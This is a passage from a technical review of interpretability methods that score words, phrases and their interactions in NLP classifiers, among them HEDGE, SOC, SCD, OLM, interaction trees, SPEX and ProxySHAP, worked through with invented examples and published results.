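HEDGE doesn't subtract the score of an empty span. This makes no difference for classifier A, which is neutral when no words are visible, but a real classifier may favour one label even when its input is all padding. If it gave "negative" a probability of 0.7 on such input, HEDGE would give an empty span a score of +0.4, and the scores for real spans would include the same bias. This affects only the importance scores, because HEDGE's interaction step uses a separate formula.

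For classifier B, which has no interaction, occlusion gives +0.45 for "not", −0.05 for "good" and +0.40 for the pair. Subtracting 0.50 from the direct feed scores gives the same numbers. So both methods distinguish the two classifiers, which Shapley values could not do.

### When fragments mislead

Direct feed assumes that a classifier's response to a fragment reveals something about how it treats the same words in a full sentence. Jin and colleagues built a model that violates this assumption by training an LSTM on the usual film reviews and also on isolated words with reversed labels. The model was as accurate on reviews as the original LSTM but responded to single words in the opposite way.

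Direct feed's word scores for the original LSTM had a correlation of 0.68 with the weights of a linear classifier trained on the same task. For the altered model, the correlation was −0.38. The scores accurately measured how the model responded to isolated words, but they gave little information about how those words affected its output in reviews. HEDGE's score would presumably fail in the same way, because it also depends on the model's output for the isolated span.

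A classifier like this would have to be built deliberately. A more realistic worry is that training only on whole sentences does nothing to ensure that a model handles fragments sensibly. Direct feed should be safer for classifiers also trained on short phrases, such as those Li and colleagues trained on the phrases of the Stanford treebank.

The results also depend on the task. Jin and colleagues tested a BERT model on TACRED, a dataset in which the classifier must name the relation between two entities in a sentence, such as people or organisations. Direct feed's word scores correlated at 0.20 with the linear weights, compared with 0.76 for occlusion. One likely reason is that a single word gives very little information about the relation between two entities.

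### Two requirements for a phrase score

Jin and colleagues argued that scores in a hierarchical explanation should be non-additive and context independent. Non-additivity should mean that the method doesn't force a phrase's score to equal the sum of its words' scores. The literal reading, that the two must differ, is too strong because the words in "not good" don't interact in classifier B, so the phrase's score there should equal the sum.

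Context independence means that a phrase keeps the same score when the words around it change. The argument for it starts from the definition of an interaction. To find out what "not" and "good" contribute together beyond their separate contributions, one needs a score for each word on its own. If the score of "good" already depends on "not", the subtraction goes wrong, as it did for occlusion above. A hierarchy that builds up from single words may join a phrase to any of the words around it, so Jin and colleagues require independence from the whole context:

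$$\phi(p, x) = \phi(p, \tilde{x})$$

for any two texts $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ that contain $p$.

The last step is questionable, because measuring the interaction between two phrases only requires scores that don't depend on the other phrase in the pair. The rest of the sentence could stay as it is. Chen and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They consider other spans in the text when they measure interactions, on the grounds that how two phrases interact depends heavily on their context.

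CD meets the first requirement but not the second. In the earlier ReLU example, the phrase contributed $\beta = 2$ to a unit and everything else contributed $\gamma = -3$, and the averaging rule gave the phrase a share of 1. Now suppose that the other words change so that $\gamma = +3$, while the phrase still contributes 2:

$$\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl([\text{ReLU}(2) - \text{ReLU}(0)] + [\text{ReLU}(5) - \text{ReLU}(3)]\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 2) = 2$$

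The phrase's share has doubled, although nothing about the phrase has changed.

The later ReLU rule of Singh and colleagues gives the phrase a value of 2 in both cases, because it ignores $\gamma$. But context still affects the phrase's value through their rule for dividing the bias in linear layers. In the earlier example, with $W\beta = 3$, $W\gamma = -1$ and a bias of 2, the phrase got 4.5. If $W\gamma$ changes to −3, the phrase gets only half of the bias, and its value falls to 4. The max-pooling rule also depends on context, because the other words help determine which position in the sentence the network keeps.

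Direct feed meets both requirements, since a phrase fed in alone gets the same output whatever sentence it came from. The two requirements therefore give no reason to prefer a more complicated method. The reason to prefer one is that direct feed gives the classifier a fragment, whereas a good method should remove the influence of the particular context while still giving the classifier something like a normal sentence.

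### Averaging over replacement neighbours

Jin and colleagues try to do this by averaging over many contexts. They define the N-context independent importance of a phrase as

$$\phi(p, x) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_\delta}\bigl[\,s(x_{-\delta};\, \hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\delta} \setminus p;\, \hat{x}_\delta)\,\bigr]$$

Here $x_{-\delta}$ is the text without the $N$ words next to the phrase, $\hat{x}_\delta$ is a set of replacement words for those positions, and $s$ is the classifier's score before softmax. The bracketed term is an ordinary occlusion score for the phrase in its new surroundings. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this score over replacements, weighted by how likely each one is given the phrase and the remaining words. If $N$ is large enough to cover the whole sentence, the formula gives the phrase's average occlusion score over all texts that contain it.

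To estimate the average, Jin and colleagues trained a small LSTM language model on the classifier's training texts. The model estimates which words are likely to come next in either direction, so it could fill in words before and after the phrase. Collecting real sentences that contain the phrase would be simpler and works for common words, but many longer phrases occur only once in a dataset.

Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) uses the language model as follows:

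1. Remove the $N$ words next to the phrase.
2. Draw replacements for them from the language model.
3. Run the classifier on the new text, then again with padding in place of the phrase, and record the difference.
4. Repeat this for $K$ sets of replacements and average the differences.

The main experiments used $N = 10$ and $K = 20$. Each score therefore takes 40 runs of the classifier, plus the language model's computation. A binary parse tree of a twenty-word sentence has 39 spans, counting the single words, so scoring all of them takes 1,560 classifier runs.

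Suppose SOC scores "good" in "not good", and the language model draws four replacements for "not". The table uses the invented classifier A again and, for simplicity, shows the probability of "negative" instead of the score before softmax.

| Neighbour drawn | "good" visible | "good" masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "very" | 0.04 | 0.50 | −0.46 |
| "a" | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| "really" | 0.06 | 0.50 | −0.44 |
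| "not" | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 |

The average is −0.25, so "good" counts as a positive word, whereas occlusion in the original text gave it +0.30. If SOC gives "not" a score of +0.10, the interaction is 0.40 − (−0.15) = 0.55. The sign is now right, but the value is below the 0.7 calculated from the isolated words, mainly because one of the four draws restored "not".

The scores can also be noisy. With differences as spread out as those in the example, an average of 20 draws would typically be off by about 0.08.

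In real classifiers, a phrase's score can also differ from the sum of its words' scores. The code released with the paper, INK Lab's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), includes sample output for a phrase from a film review. "Best" scores 0.83 and "film" 0.10, but "best film" scores only 0.81. "The" scores 0.18, and "the best film" scores 1.00.

### Replacing the phrase instead of its neighbours

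SOC replaces the phrase with padding. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) instead keep the neighbours and replace the word with samples from BERT, to avoid the unnatural text that plain masking produces. Their method, OLM, scores a word as the output for the original text minus the average output for the versions with replacements.

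OLM compares a word with others that might have stood in its place, while deletion measures the effect of removing it. In the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", only OLM, of the methods compared, gave "forced" a high score. Deleting the word makes little difference, presumably because "condescending" is enough for a negative prediction. But when BERT replaced "forced" with "warm", the probability of "negative" dropped to 0.0007, while with "cold" it stayed at 1. On SST-2, OLM's scores had an average correlation of only 0.52 with those from deleting words and 0.47 with those from using an unknown-word token.

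OLM's scores still depend on context, because the neighbours stay fixed. Jin and colleagues point out that SOC could use the language model to draw new neighbours and then new words in place of the phrase. They found no evidence that the second step improved the results.

### Sampling inside the network

Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD) applies the same averaging inside CD. The algorithm first draws $K$ versions of the text with new neighbours around the phrase. It runs the classifier on each version and records the input $h$ to every activation function. It then splits the network's activations for the phrase as CD does, but with a different rule at each activation function $\sigma$:

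$$\beta' = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[\sigma(h_k) - \sigma(h_k - \beta)\bigr]$$

Each term is the change in the unit's output when the phrase's contribution is removed from one of the sampled inputs. In the ReLU example with $\beta = 2$, suppose that the other words in four sampled texts contribute −3, −1, 0 and +3. Removing the phrase lowers the output by 0, 1, 2 and 2, so the phrase's share is the average, 1.25. With the same sampled texts, the share is 1.25 whether the other words in the original text contributed −3 or +3.

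SCD also changes how CD treats the products in an LSTM. CD assigns a product between the phrase and another word to $\gamma$. SCD uses

$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\beta_1 + \gamma_1) \odot (\beta_2 + \gamma_2) - \gamma_1 \odot \gamma_2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\beta_1 \odot \beta_2 + \beta_1 \odot \gamma_2 + \gamma_1 \odot \beta_2\bigr]$$

so the phrase gets credit for its usual interactions with its neighbours. A word like "very", which does most of its work by strengthening other words, can therefore get a substantial score of its own. SCD takes as much engineering work as CD, which SOC avoids.

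### How much context to replace

Jin and colleagues varied $N$ and $K$ for both algorithms on SST-2. They measured how well word scores agreed with the weights of a linear classifier and how well phrase scores agreed with human sentiment ratings. Both kinds of agreement improved as $K$ grew. They also improved as $N$ grew from small values, then levelled off. Jin and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that words seldom interact with others far away. It may also have occurred because many review sentences are short, so ten neighbours already make up most of the context.

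They also tried filling the neighbouring positions with padding instead of sampled words, but sampling did much better for the same $N$. With $N = 0$, SOC is plain occlusion. Replacing the entire context with padding instead gives the output for the phrase alone minus the output for pure padding, which is direct feed with the starting value subtracted. The advantage of sampling over padding therefore suggests that realistic surroundings matter and that removing the original context is not enough.

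But both benchmarks favour scores that don't depend on context. A linear classifier gives each word the same weight in every sentence, and the human ratings describe phrases out of context. Scores that average out the context should therefore agree better with these benchmarks, even if they describe the model's handling of a particular sentence less accurately. The comparison with padding is less affected, because both versions remove the original neighbouring words.

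### Average behaviour and the single prediction

A context-independent score describes how a classifier treats a phrase on average, but people reading an explanation usually want to understand one prediction. In the text "not good", SOC scores "good" at −0.25, although the word makes classifier A more confident of "negative" there. Occlusion is the better method for finding out what would happen if the word were deleted from this text.

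Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they treat hierarchical explanation as a global problem, one about a model's general behaviour. They argue that global scores can explain individual predictions well when arranged in a hierarchy. They point to their better results with human judges, and to effects such as negation that additive explanations of single predictions miss. They add that people can use both kinds of explanation together.

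The results with human judges are inconclusive, since people may prefer a less faithful explanation. The argument about the hierarchy is stronger. A longer span leaves less context to replace, and the whole text leaves none, so the score at the top of the hierarchy describes this text alone. In the example, the scores are +0.10 for "not", −0.25 for "good" and +0.40 for "not good". Together they show that a normally positive word has become part of a negative phrase, an effect specific to this text that appears at the level where the two words join.

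This works less well when the important words join late. If "good" depends on a word at the other end of a long sentence, the hierarchy may show it as positive at every level except the last few. Words with several uses are also a problem. A classifier might treat "unpredictable" as praise for a thriller and criticism of a car, and an average over both uses could be close to zero. The average also depends on the language model, because one trained on film reviews will put a phrase in different contexts from one trained on news.

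Sometimes average behaviour is exactly what people want to know about. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, studied classifiers that treated words such as "muslim" and "black" as signs of hate speech wherever they occurred. They used SOC to measure this bias in BERT, then added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} [\phi(w)]^2$$

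$\mathcal{L}'$ is the ordinary training loss, $S$ is the list of group names, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes each group name's score towards zero. With SOC scores, the penalty applies to the name's average effect, so the classifier can still learn that the name matters in combination with hateful language. With occlusion scores, the penalty also discourages the name from having an effect in the particular post.

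Kennedy and colleagues compared the two penalties on posts from the social network Gab. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. They also measured accuracy on 12,500 New York Times articles that mention the groups, assuming that these articles contain no hate speech outside quotations. The table shows percentages averaged over ten training runs.

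| Penalty | F1 on Gab | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| SOC, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| SOC, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

With the stronger SOC penalty, the classifier did about as well on the news articles as with the occlusion penalty and lost less of its ability to detect hate speech, though the 2.6-point gap in F1 is about as large as the variation between training runs. On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, both penalties gave 95.4% accuracy on news articles, with an F1 of 55.0 for SOC and 53.8 for occlusion. The results on both datasets favor SOC, as the argument predicts, but only slightly.

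## Measuring how strongly words and phrases interact

In classifier A, the interaction between "not" and "good" is 0.7, which is the joint effect of the two words minus the sum of their separate effects. This was easy to calculate because the text had no other words. In a longer review, the interaction may be stronger or weaker when the classifier also receives the other words, so a measure of interaction has to specify which of them are included. Measures also differ in how many words they can include in an interaction and in whether they keep its sign.

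### Pairs of spans

Take two spans $a$ and $b$, and let $S$ be a set of other spans that are visible at the same time. The pairwise interaction term is

$$\gamma(a,b,S) = v(S \cup \{a,b\}) - v(S \cup \{a\}) - v(S \cup \{b\}) + v(S)$$

where $v$ is the classifier's output when only the listed spans are visible. The term equals the effect of $b$ with $a$ visible minus the effect of $b$ with $a$ masked. In classifier A, "good" raises the probability of "negative" by 0.30 when "not" is visible and lowers it by 0.40 when "not" is masked. The difference is 0.70.

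Now suppose the review reads "not good, a dreadful mess", and the last three words alone make "negative" very likely. The table gives invented probabilities of "negative" for this text.

| Visible part of "not good" | "a dreadful mess" masked | "a dreadful mess" visible |
|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0.50 | 0.971 |
| "not" | 0.60 | 0.980 |
| "good" | 0.10 | 0.786 |
| both words | 0.90 | 0.997 |
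| Interaction term | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The interaction is much smaller in the right-hand column because the probability is already near 1 and has little room to rise.

The Shapley interaction index averages the term over all such contexts. For a text divided into a set $N$ of $n$ spans,

$$\phi(a,b) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{a,b\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\;\gamma(a,b,S)$$

Every possible size of $S$ gets the same total weight, and sets of the same size share that weight equally. If "a dreadful mess" counts as one span, there are only two contexts, and the index is the average of 0.70 and 0.20, or 0.45.

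Chen and colleagues use this index in HEDGE to decide where to cut a text, with the probability of the predicted label as $v$. Calculating the index exactly soon takes too much computation. Once a twenty-word sentence has been cut into single words, the 18 words outside each pair form 262,144 possible contexts. Each context needs four runs of the classifier, so a single score would take over a million runs.

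HEDGE therefore counts only $m$ neighbouring spans as context. With $m = 2$, the setting in the main experiments, there are at most four contexts: neither neighbour visible (weight 1/3), only one of them (1/6), only the other (1/6), or both (1/3). A score now takes at most 16 runs, however long the text is. To divide a twenty-word sentence, HEDGE considers 190 possible cuts, which takes at most 3,040 runs. Chen and colleagues say that a larger $m$ can improve the results, but each extra neighbour doubles the number of runs.

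The saving depends on the assumption that words interact mainly with their neighbours. Restricting $S$ to the neighbourhood also keeps all spans outside it masked in every run. When HEDGE compares two single words late in the process, the classifier therefore receives at most four spans of the review. As with direct feed, the score may then be misleading because the classifier may treat fragments differently from whole sentences.

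### Groups of any size

HEDGE's measure compares two spans and treats each as a unit. *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) defines a single number, the interaction benefit, for all the interactions inside a group of any size. One of its examples is the sentence "he is a green hand", where "green hand" means a novice, although neither word means that alone.

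The interaction benefit of a group $G$ is

$$B(G) = \phi([G]) - \sum_{a \in G} \phi(a)$$

$\phi([G])$ is the group's Shapley value among the remaining words of the text, with the group treated as a single word that is either fully visible or fully masked. For a word $a$ in the group, $\phi(a)$ is its Shapley value among the words outside the group, with the rest of the group permanently masked.

The permanent masking is necessary because ordinary Shapley values already include the interaction. For "not" and "good", these values are +0.45 and −0.05, which add up to the joint effect of 0.40, so subtracting them from it would give zero. With the other word masked, the values are +0.10 and −0.40, so the interaction benefit is 0.40 − (−0.30) = 0.70.

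For two words, the interaction benefit always equals the exact Shapley interaction index, because both average the same differences over the same contexts. They part ways with larger groups. Take "not very good", and add four invented probabilities of "negative" to those of classifier A: 0.50 for "very", 0.60 for "not very", 0.04 for "very good" and 0.80 for the whole text. The joint effect is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The separate effects are +0.10, 0 and −0.40, so

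$$B(\text{not very good}) = 0.30 - (0.10 + 0 - 0.40) = 0.60$$

Zhang and colleagues then divide the total between any two parts of the group:

$$B(G) = B(G_1) + B(G_2) + B_{\text{between}}(G_1, G_2)$$

Let the parts be "not" and "very good". A single word has no internal interaction, so $B(\text{not}) = 0$. The interaction between "very" and "good" is −0.06 with "not" masked and −0.10 with "not" visible, for an average of −0.08. That leaves 0.68 for the interaction between the two parts.

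This between-part effect also has two components. The first is the sum of the interactions that need words from both parts. These are 0.70 for "not" with "good", 0 for "not" with "very", and −0.04 for an effect that appears only when all three words are visible, which add up to 0.66. The second is how much the interactions inside each part differ from their average when the other part is masked. For "very good" this is −0.06 − (−0.08) = 0.02. So almost all of the 0.68 comes from "not" combining with words in the other part, and very little from "not" changing how "very" and "good" combine.

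Repeating the division until only single words remain splits the total into between-part effects, one for each join. Each join in a tree diagram can therefore be labeled with its effect.

### Changes in another word's score

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, start from an existing scoring method such as leave-one-out or LIME. They measure how much the importance score of one group changes when they remove another. With $A(g_i)$ for the score of group $g_i$ and $A_{-g_j}(g_i)$ for its score after the removal of $g_j$, the interaction is

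$$\phi_{ij} = \bigl|A(g_i) - A_{-g_j}(g_i)\bigr| + \bigl|A(g_j) - A_{-g_i}(g_j)\bigr|$$

The groups need not be adjacent. In one example, a classifier has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and LIME gives "Buffet" a high score. Removing "buffet", which occurs elsewhere in the input, sharply lowers that score. The match between the two occurrences evidently matters, although many words may separate them.

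For "not good", leave-one-out gives "not" a score of +0.80. With "good" removed, the score of "not" is 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10, a change of 0.70. Removing "not" changes the score of "good" from +0.30 to −0.40, also a change of 0.70. The interaction is the sum of these changes, 1.4. Under leave-one-out, the two changes are always equal because each is the size of the pairwise term with the rest of the text visible, so the measure is twice the size of that term. In the review that ended with "a dreadful mess", it would be 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, because it leaves out the context in which those words are masked.

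Other scoring methods give different values. To remove a word under LIME, Ju and colleagues discard the damaged copies that contain it and refit the linear model to the rest. If all four versions of "not good" are weighted equally, removing "good" lowers the coefficient of "not" from 0.45 to 0.10, and removing "not" lowers the coefficient of "good" from −0.05 to −0.40. Each changes by 0.35, so the interaction is 0.7 instead of 1.4. Ju and colleagues see this dependence on the scoring method as an advantage, because scores from different methods mean different things and should lead to different hierarchies. However, interaction values from different methods can't be compared with each other.

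### Keeping or dropping the sign

The table compares the three measures on "not good", using leave-one-out for the last measure. With two labels, the probability of "positive" is 1 minus the probability of "negative".

| Measure | Label "negative" | Label "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.90 − 0.60 − 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.7 | 0.10 − 0.40 − 0.90 + 0.50 = −0.7 |
| Interaction benefit | 0.40 − (0.10 − 0.40) = 0.7 | −0.40 − (−0.10 + 0.40) = −0.7 |
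| Ju and colleagues' measure | 0.70 + 0.70 = 1.4 | 0.70 + 0.70 = 1.4 |

A signed measure shows which label gains from the combination. Together, "not" and "good" favour "negative" more than their separate effects would suggest, and they count against "positive" by the same amount. The figure of 1.4 shows only that the words interact strongly.

Words with a negative interaction may just repeat each other, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as adversarial. Suppose "dull" and "lifeless" each raise the probability of the label "negative" from 0.50 to 0.90, and together they raise it to 0.95. Their interaction is 0.95 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.50 = −0.35, even though each word alone makes "negative" more likely. Dropping the sign doesn't help, because repetition and reversal then both give positive numbers.

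The sign also causes problems when it is used to group words. HEDGE cuts a text where the index is lowest, which Chen and colleagues describe as the weakest interaction. But a strong negative interaction, such as −0.7, scores lower than no interaction at all. In a favourable review that calls the plot "not good", HEDGE will tend to separate "not" from "good" early, even though they interact strongly. HEDGE made this kind of mistake in Zhang and colleagues' tests on small functions built from AND and OR. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by comparing absolute values when they group words, while still reporting the sign. This seems better, because whether two words belong together shouldn't depend on which label the rest of the review supports.

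Ju and colleagues lose a second piece of information when they add the two changes together, namely which word affects which. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, keep both the sign and the direction. They treat the importance score of word $i$ as the winnings of a game among the other words, and use each other word's Shapley value in that game as its influence on $i$. If the importance scores are themselves Shapley values, the results for "not good" are

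$$\phi_{\text{not}} = 0.10 + 0.35, \qquad \phi_{\text{good}} = -0.40 + 0.35$$

In each sum, the first number is the word's effect by itself and the second is the other word's influence. The −0.05 for "good" is small because the influence of "not" nearly cancels a strong effect of −0.40. The two influences add up to the interaction of 0.70.

Shapley values always divide a pair's interaction equally, but scores based on a network's internals need not. Baniecki and colleagues tried one such method on Gemma 3, a language model from Google, with a prompt that mentioned a pulmonary embolism. The presence of "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", but the presence of "pulmonary" lowered the score of "embolism". Ju's sum would have hidden that the two influences had opposite signs. Baniecki and colleagues describe their work on language models as a qualitative look at a few prompts, and they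 did not test whether those explanations were faithful.

### Probabilities or raw scores

All these calculations used probabilities, as HEDGE does. Zhang and colleagues instead use the predicted label's score before the softmax. Whether there is an interaction at all can depend on this choice.

With two labels, the difference between the raw scores is the log-odds, the logarithm of one probability divided by the other. On this scale, the interaction between "not" and "good" in classifier A is about 4.0. It stays at 4.0 when "a dreadful mess" becomes visible because, in this invented example, those words always add 3.5 to the log-odds. The drop from 0.70 to 0.20 came entirely from converting the scores to probabilities. Classifier B's probabilities are perfectly additive, but it has an interaction of −0.55 on the log-odds scale.

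Interactions can be measured in probabilities or raw scores, and neither is the correct scale. Probabilities are what the user sees, but a probability near 0 or 1 can't go much lower or higher, which makes words look as if they interact when they don't. Raw scores avoid that problem, but they can show large interactions that barely affect the prediction. An interaction score is hard to interpret without knowing which output it refers to.

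### Sampling error

Zhang and colleagues estimate their Shapley values from random samples. To check the estimates, they scored each sentence twice and divided the difference between the two sets of word scores by the average size of the scores. The scores became stable at about 1,000 samples. For sentences of up to ten words, they also computed exact interaction benefits by trying every subset, and found the estimates accurate enough above 1,000 samples.

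BERT was much less stable than the other networks and had larger errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to BERT's more complex interactions, which is plausible because a word whose effect varies more across contexts needs more samples for a reliable average. They used 2,000 samples when they later studied how words contributed to predictions.

Interactions are harder to estimate than word scores because they are differences between uncertain numbers. The interaction benefit of a five-word group is the group's estimated Shapley value minus the estimated Shapley values of its five words. If the errors in these six estimates are independent and equally large, the result has about 2.4 times the error of a single estimate.

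Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, derived a limit on the variance of one common sampling method. For interactions among $k$ inputs, with $k$ at least 2, the limit grows in proportion to

$$\frac{n^{k-1}}{\text{number of samples}}$$

For a text of 50 words, this limit is 50 times as large for groups of three as for pairs. Ju and colleagues reduce noise in LIME differently. They draw 2,000 damaged copies once and reuse them for every removal. Each refit then has only about half the copies, but a score can't change merely because of a new random draw.

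### Beyond pairs

Scores for words and pairs leave out effects that need three or more words. A complete account uses Möbius coefficients, one for each group of words. A group's coefficient is the effect that remains after subtracting the coefficients of all smaller groups within it. In "not very good", the coefficient of the three-word group is −0.04. The coefficients add up exactly to the classifier's output, but a text of $n$ words has $2^n$ of them, so they are no simpler than a list of the classifier's outputs for every group.

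Most methods therefore limit interactions to a chosen number of words, called the order. The Shapley-Taylor index, which Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal proposed in 2020, keeps the Möbius coefficients below that order. It divides the effect of each larger group equally among the groups of the chosen order within it. With pairs as the limit, each pair in "not very good" gets a third of the three-word effect of −0.04, so the score of "not" and "good" falls from 0.70 to about 0.69. Faith-Shap, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar proposed in 2023, instead fits a regression with terms for both words and groups to find the scores that best predict the classifier's outputs. It is close to LIME with interaction terms added.

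Integrated Hessians, from Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, applies integrated gradients to a word's integrated-gradients score to find how that score depends on another word. Baniecki and colleagues point out that it can attribute part of an interaction to a single input. For the function $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, the second input has no effect by itself, yet the method assigns it four ninths of the interaction as an individual effect. The method also relies on derivatives that vanish in standard ReLU networks. Archipelago, which Tsang and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead uses differences between outputs, much like the pairwise term above.

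The regression methods scale poorly with text length. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five. Software that lists every group usually becomes impractical at around 20 inputs, and many sentences have more words than that.

### Long inputs and large language models

Most of those millions of groups have almost no effect. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses this sparsity to find the important interactions without listing every candidate. It needs only a model's outputs, so it also works on commercial language models whose weights are secret.

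SPEX describes the model with Fourier coefficients, one for each group $T$ of inputs:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S)$$

For the pair in "not good", this gives (0.50 − 0.60 − 0.10 + 0.90)/4 = 0.175, which is a quarter of the interaction term and the amount by which the best linear model missed each of the four probabilities. Fourier coefficients contain the same information as Möbius coefficients, but calculating the Fourier coefficients doesn't amplify small errors in the outputs. An earlier method by some of the same researchers used Möbius coefficients and failed in practice because it amplified noise.

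The search works roughly as follows:

1. SPEX runs the model on a block of 256 masked inputs. The masks follow an algebraic pattern that combines all the coefficients into 256 sums. Since few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the block with shifted masks, which switch a fixed set of inputs between visible and masked. Each shift reverses the sign of some coefficients, depending on which inputs belong to their groups. The sequence of signs therefore identifies the group.
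3. Small coefficients in the same sum can corrupt the sequence. SPEX corrects these mistakes with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications.
4. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the sums that contain it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so SPEX repeats the search until it finds no more.

The main experiments used three blocks with different patterns. An input with 93 to 215 parts needed 31,488 runs of the model, and one with 974 to 1,992 parts needed 43,008. The number of runs grows slowly with length but is large even for short inputs. For a review of up to 14 words, trying every subset takes fewer runs than SPEX's formula requires.

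Kang and colleagues tested how well each explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 randomly masked copies of an input. They measured this with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The table shows results for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews.

| Words in review | SPEX | LIME | Shapley values | Faith-Shap, up to pairs | Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs |
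|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.82 | −0.30 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 | not feasible | not feasible |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | not feasible | not feasible |

The very poor scores for Shapley values are little evidence of their quality as explanations. Shapley values are defined to add up to the output for the full text, which doesn't make them good at predicting other outputs. The test also hides about half the words in a typical copy, so much of what it measures is behaviour on badly damaged text, which SPEX aims to predict. The comparison with LIME still shows that a list of word scores leaves out a substantial part of what the classifier does.

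The advantage was less consistent with Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, on questions that require facts from several articles. The inputs were whole sentences. With 8 to 15 sentences, SPEX reached 0.87 and LIME 0.38. With 32 to 63 sentences, SPEX reached 0.57, below the 0.59 of a regression that used single sentences and sentence pairs and weighted all masks equally.

SPEX can also find groups of words whose interactions are obscured by word scores. In "Her acting never fails to impress", it identified "never fails" as an interaction, while word-by-word methods gave "never" and "fails" separate positive scores. Another test altered the trolley problem, a moral puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people, so that the trolley was heading away from the people and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o mini still rejected the statement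 "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the rejections to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

That interpretation is reasonable, but Kang and colleagues did not test it by changing those words. They have somewhat better evidence for Llama 3.2 3B, which answered the same question correctly only 11.8% of the time. According to SPEX, many words in the final sentence, about not having stretched, pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though it gives a reason for the right answer.

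### Fewer runs with a stand-in model

Tens of thousands of runs are practical for DistilBERT but take a lot of computation for a large language model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number about tenfold by using the fact that large interactions usually contain smaller ones. If three words have a strong joint effect, pairs of those words tend to have one too. To measure how often this holds, they listed the groups with the largest Fourier coefficients for an input, removed one member at a time from each group, and checked whether the smaller group was also on the list. It was more than 80% of the time, in both sentiment classification and image captioning.

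This finding somewhat supports explanations that build large groups out of small ones. However, it doesn't show that the groups consist of neighbouring words, and it comes from only 20 inputs per task.

ProxySPEX uses this pattern by training a stand-in for the language model. It runs the real model on randomly masked inputs and fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. Decision trees suit nested interactions because each branch adds one more input to those above it. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the accuracy of the full set. For a 256-word review, the experiments used between 4,096 and 16,384 runs of the real model. Including the time to fit the trees, ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX for DistilBERT and five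 times as fast for CLIP, a larger model that matches images with text.

The inputs can also be parts of a network. Butler and colleagues switched off random sets of attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B and recorded its accuracy on American history questions. They studied 96 heads at a time, from three neighbouring layers. Interactions between heads, especially within the same layer, mattered more in the last layers than in the first. ProxySPEX also chose better sets of heads to keep than a regression that scored each head separately. The circuit methods described earlier often rank heads one at a time, so they may miss these interactions.

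ProxySPEX explains trees fitted to imitate the model, so its results are only as accurate as that imitation. The trees did poorly in simulations with large interactions that did not contain smaller ones. Thies and colleagues developed ProxySHAP to correct for such errors. It also fits trees, but then estimates interactions in the part of the model's output that the trees failed to predict, and adds them to the interactions from the trees. ProxySHAP can calculate Shapley interactions from deep trees much faster than ProxySPEX's Fourier method.

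Across 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the best regression method, often by orders of magnitude. Many of these datasets are tables, and for some the model being explained was itself made of trees, which favours a tree-based stand-in, but the advantage persisted for other kinds of model, including language models. The correction step was less reliable because it brings back the sampling error described above. It improved estimates for pairs in small problems but sometimes made estimates for larger groups worse. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is far larger than $n^{k-1}$. For groups of three in a 100-word text, that means far more than 10,000 runs.

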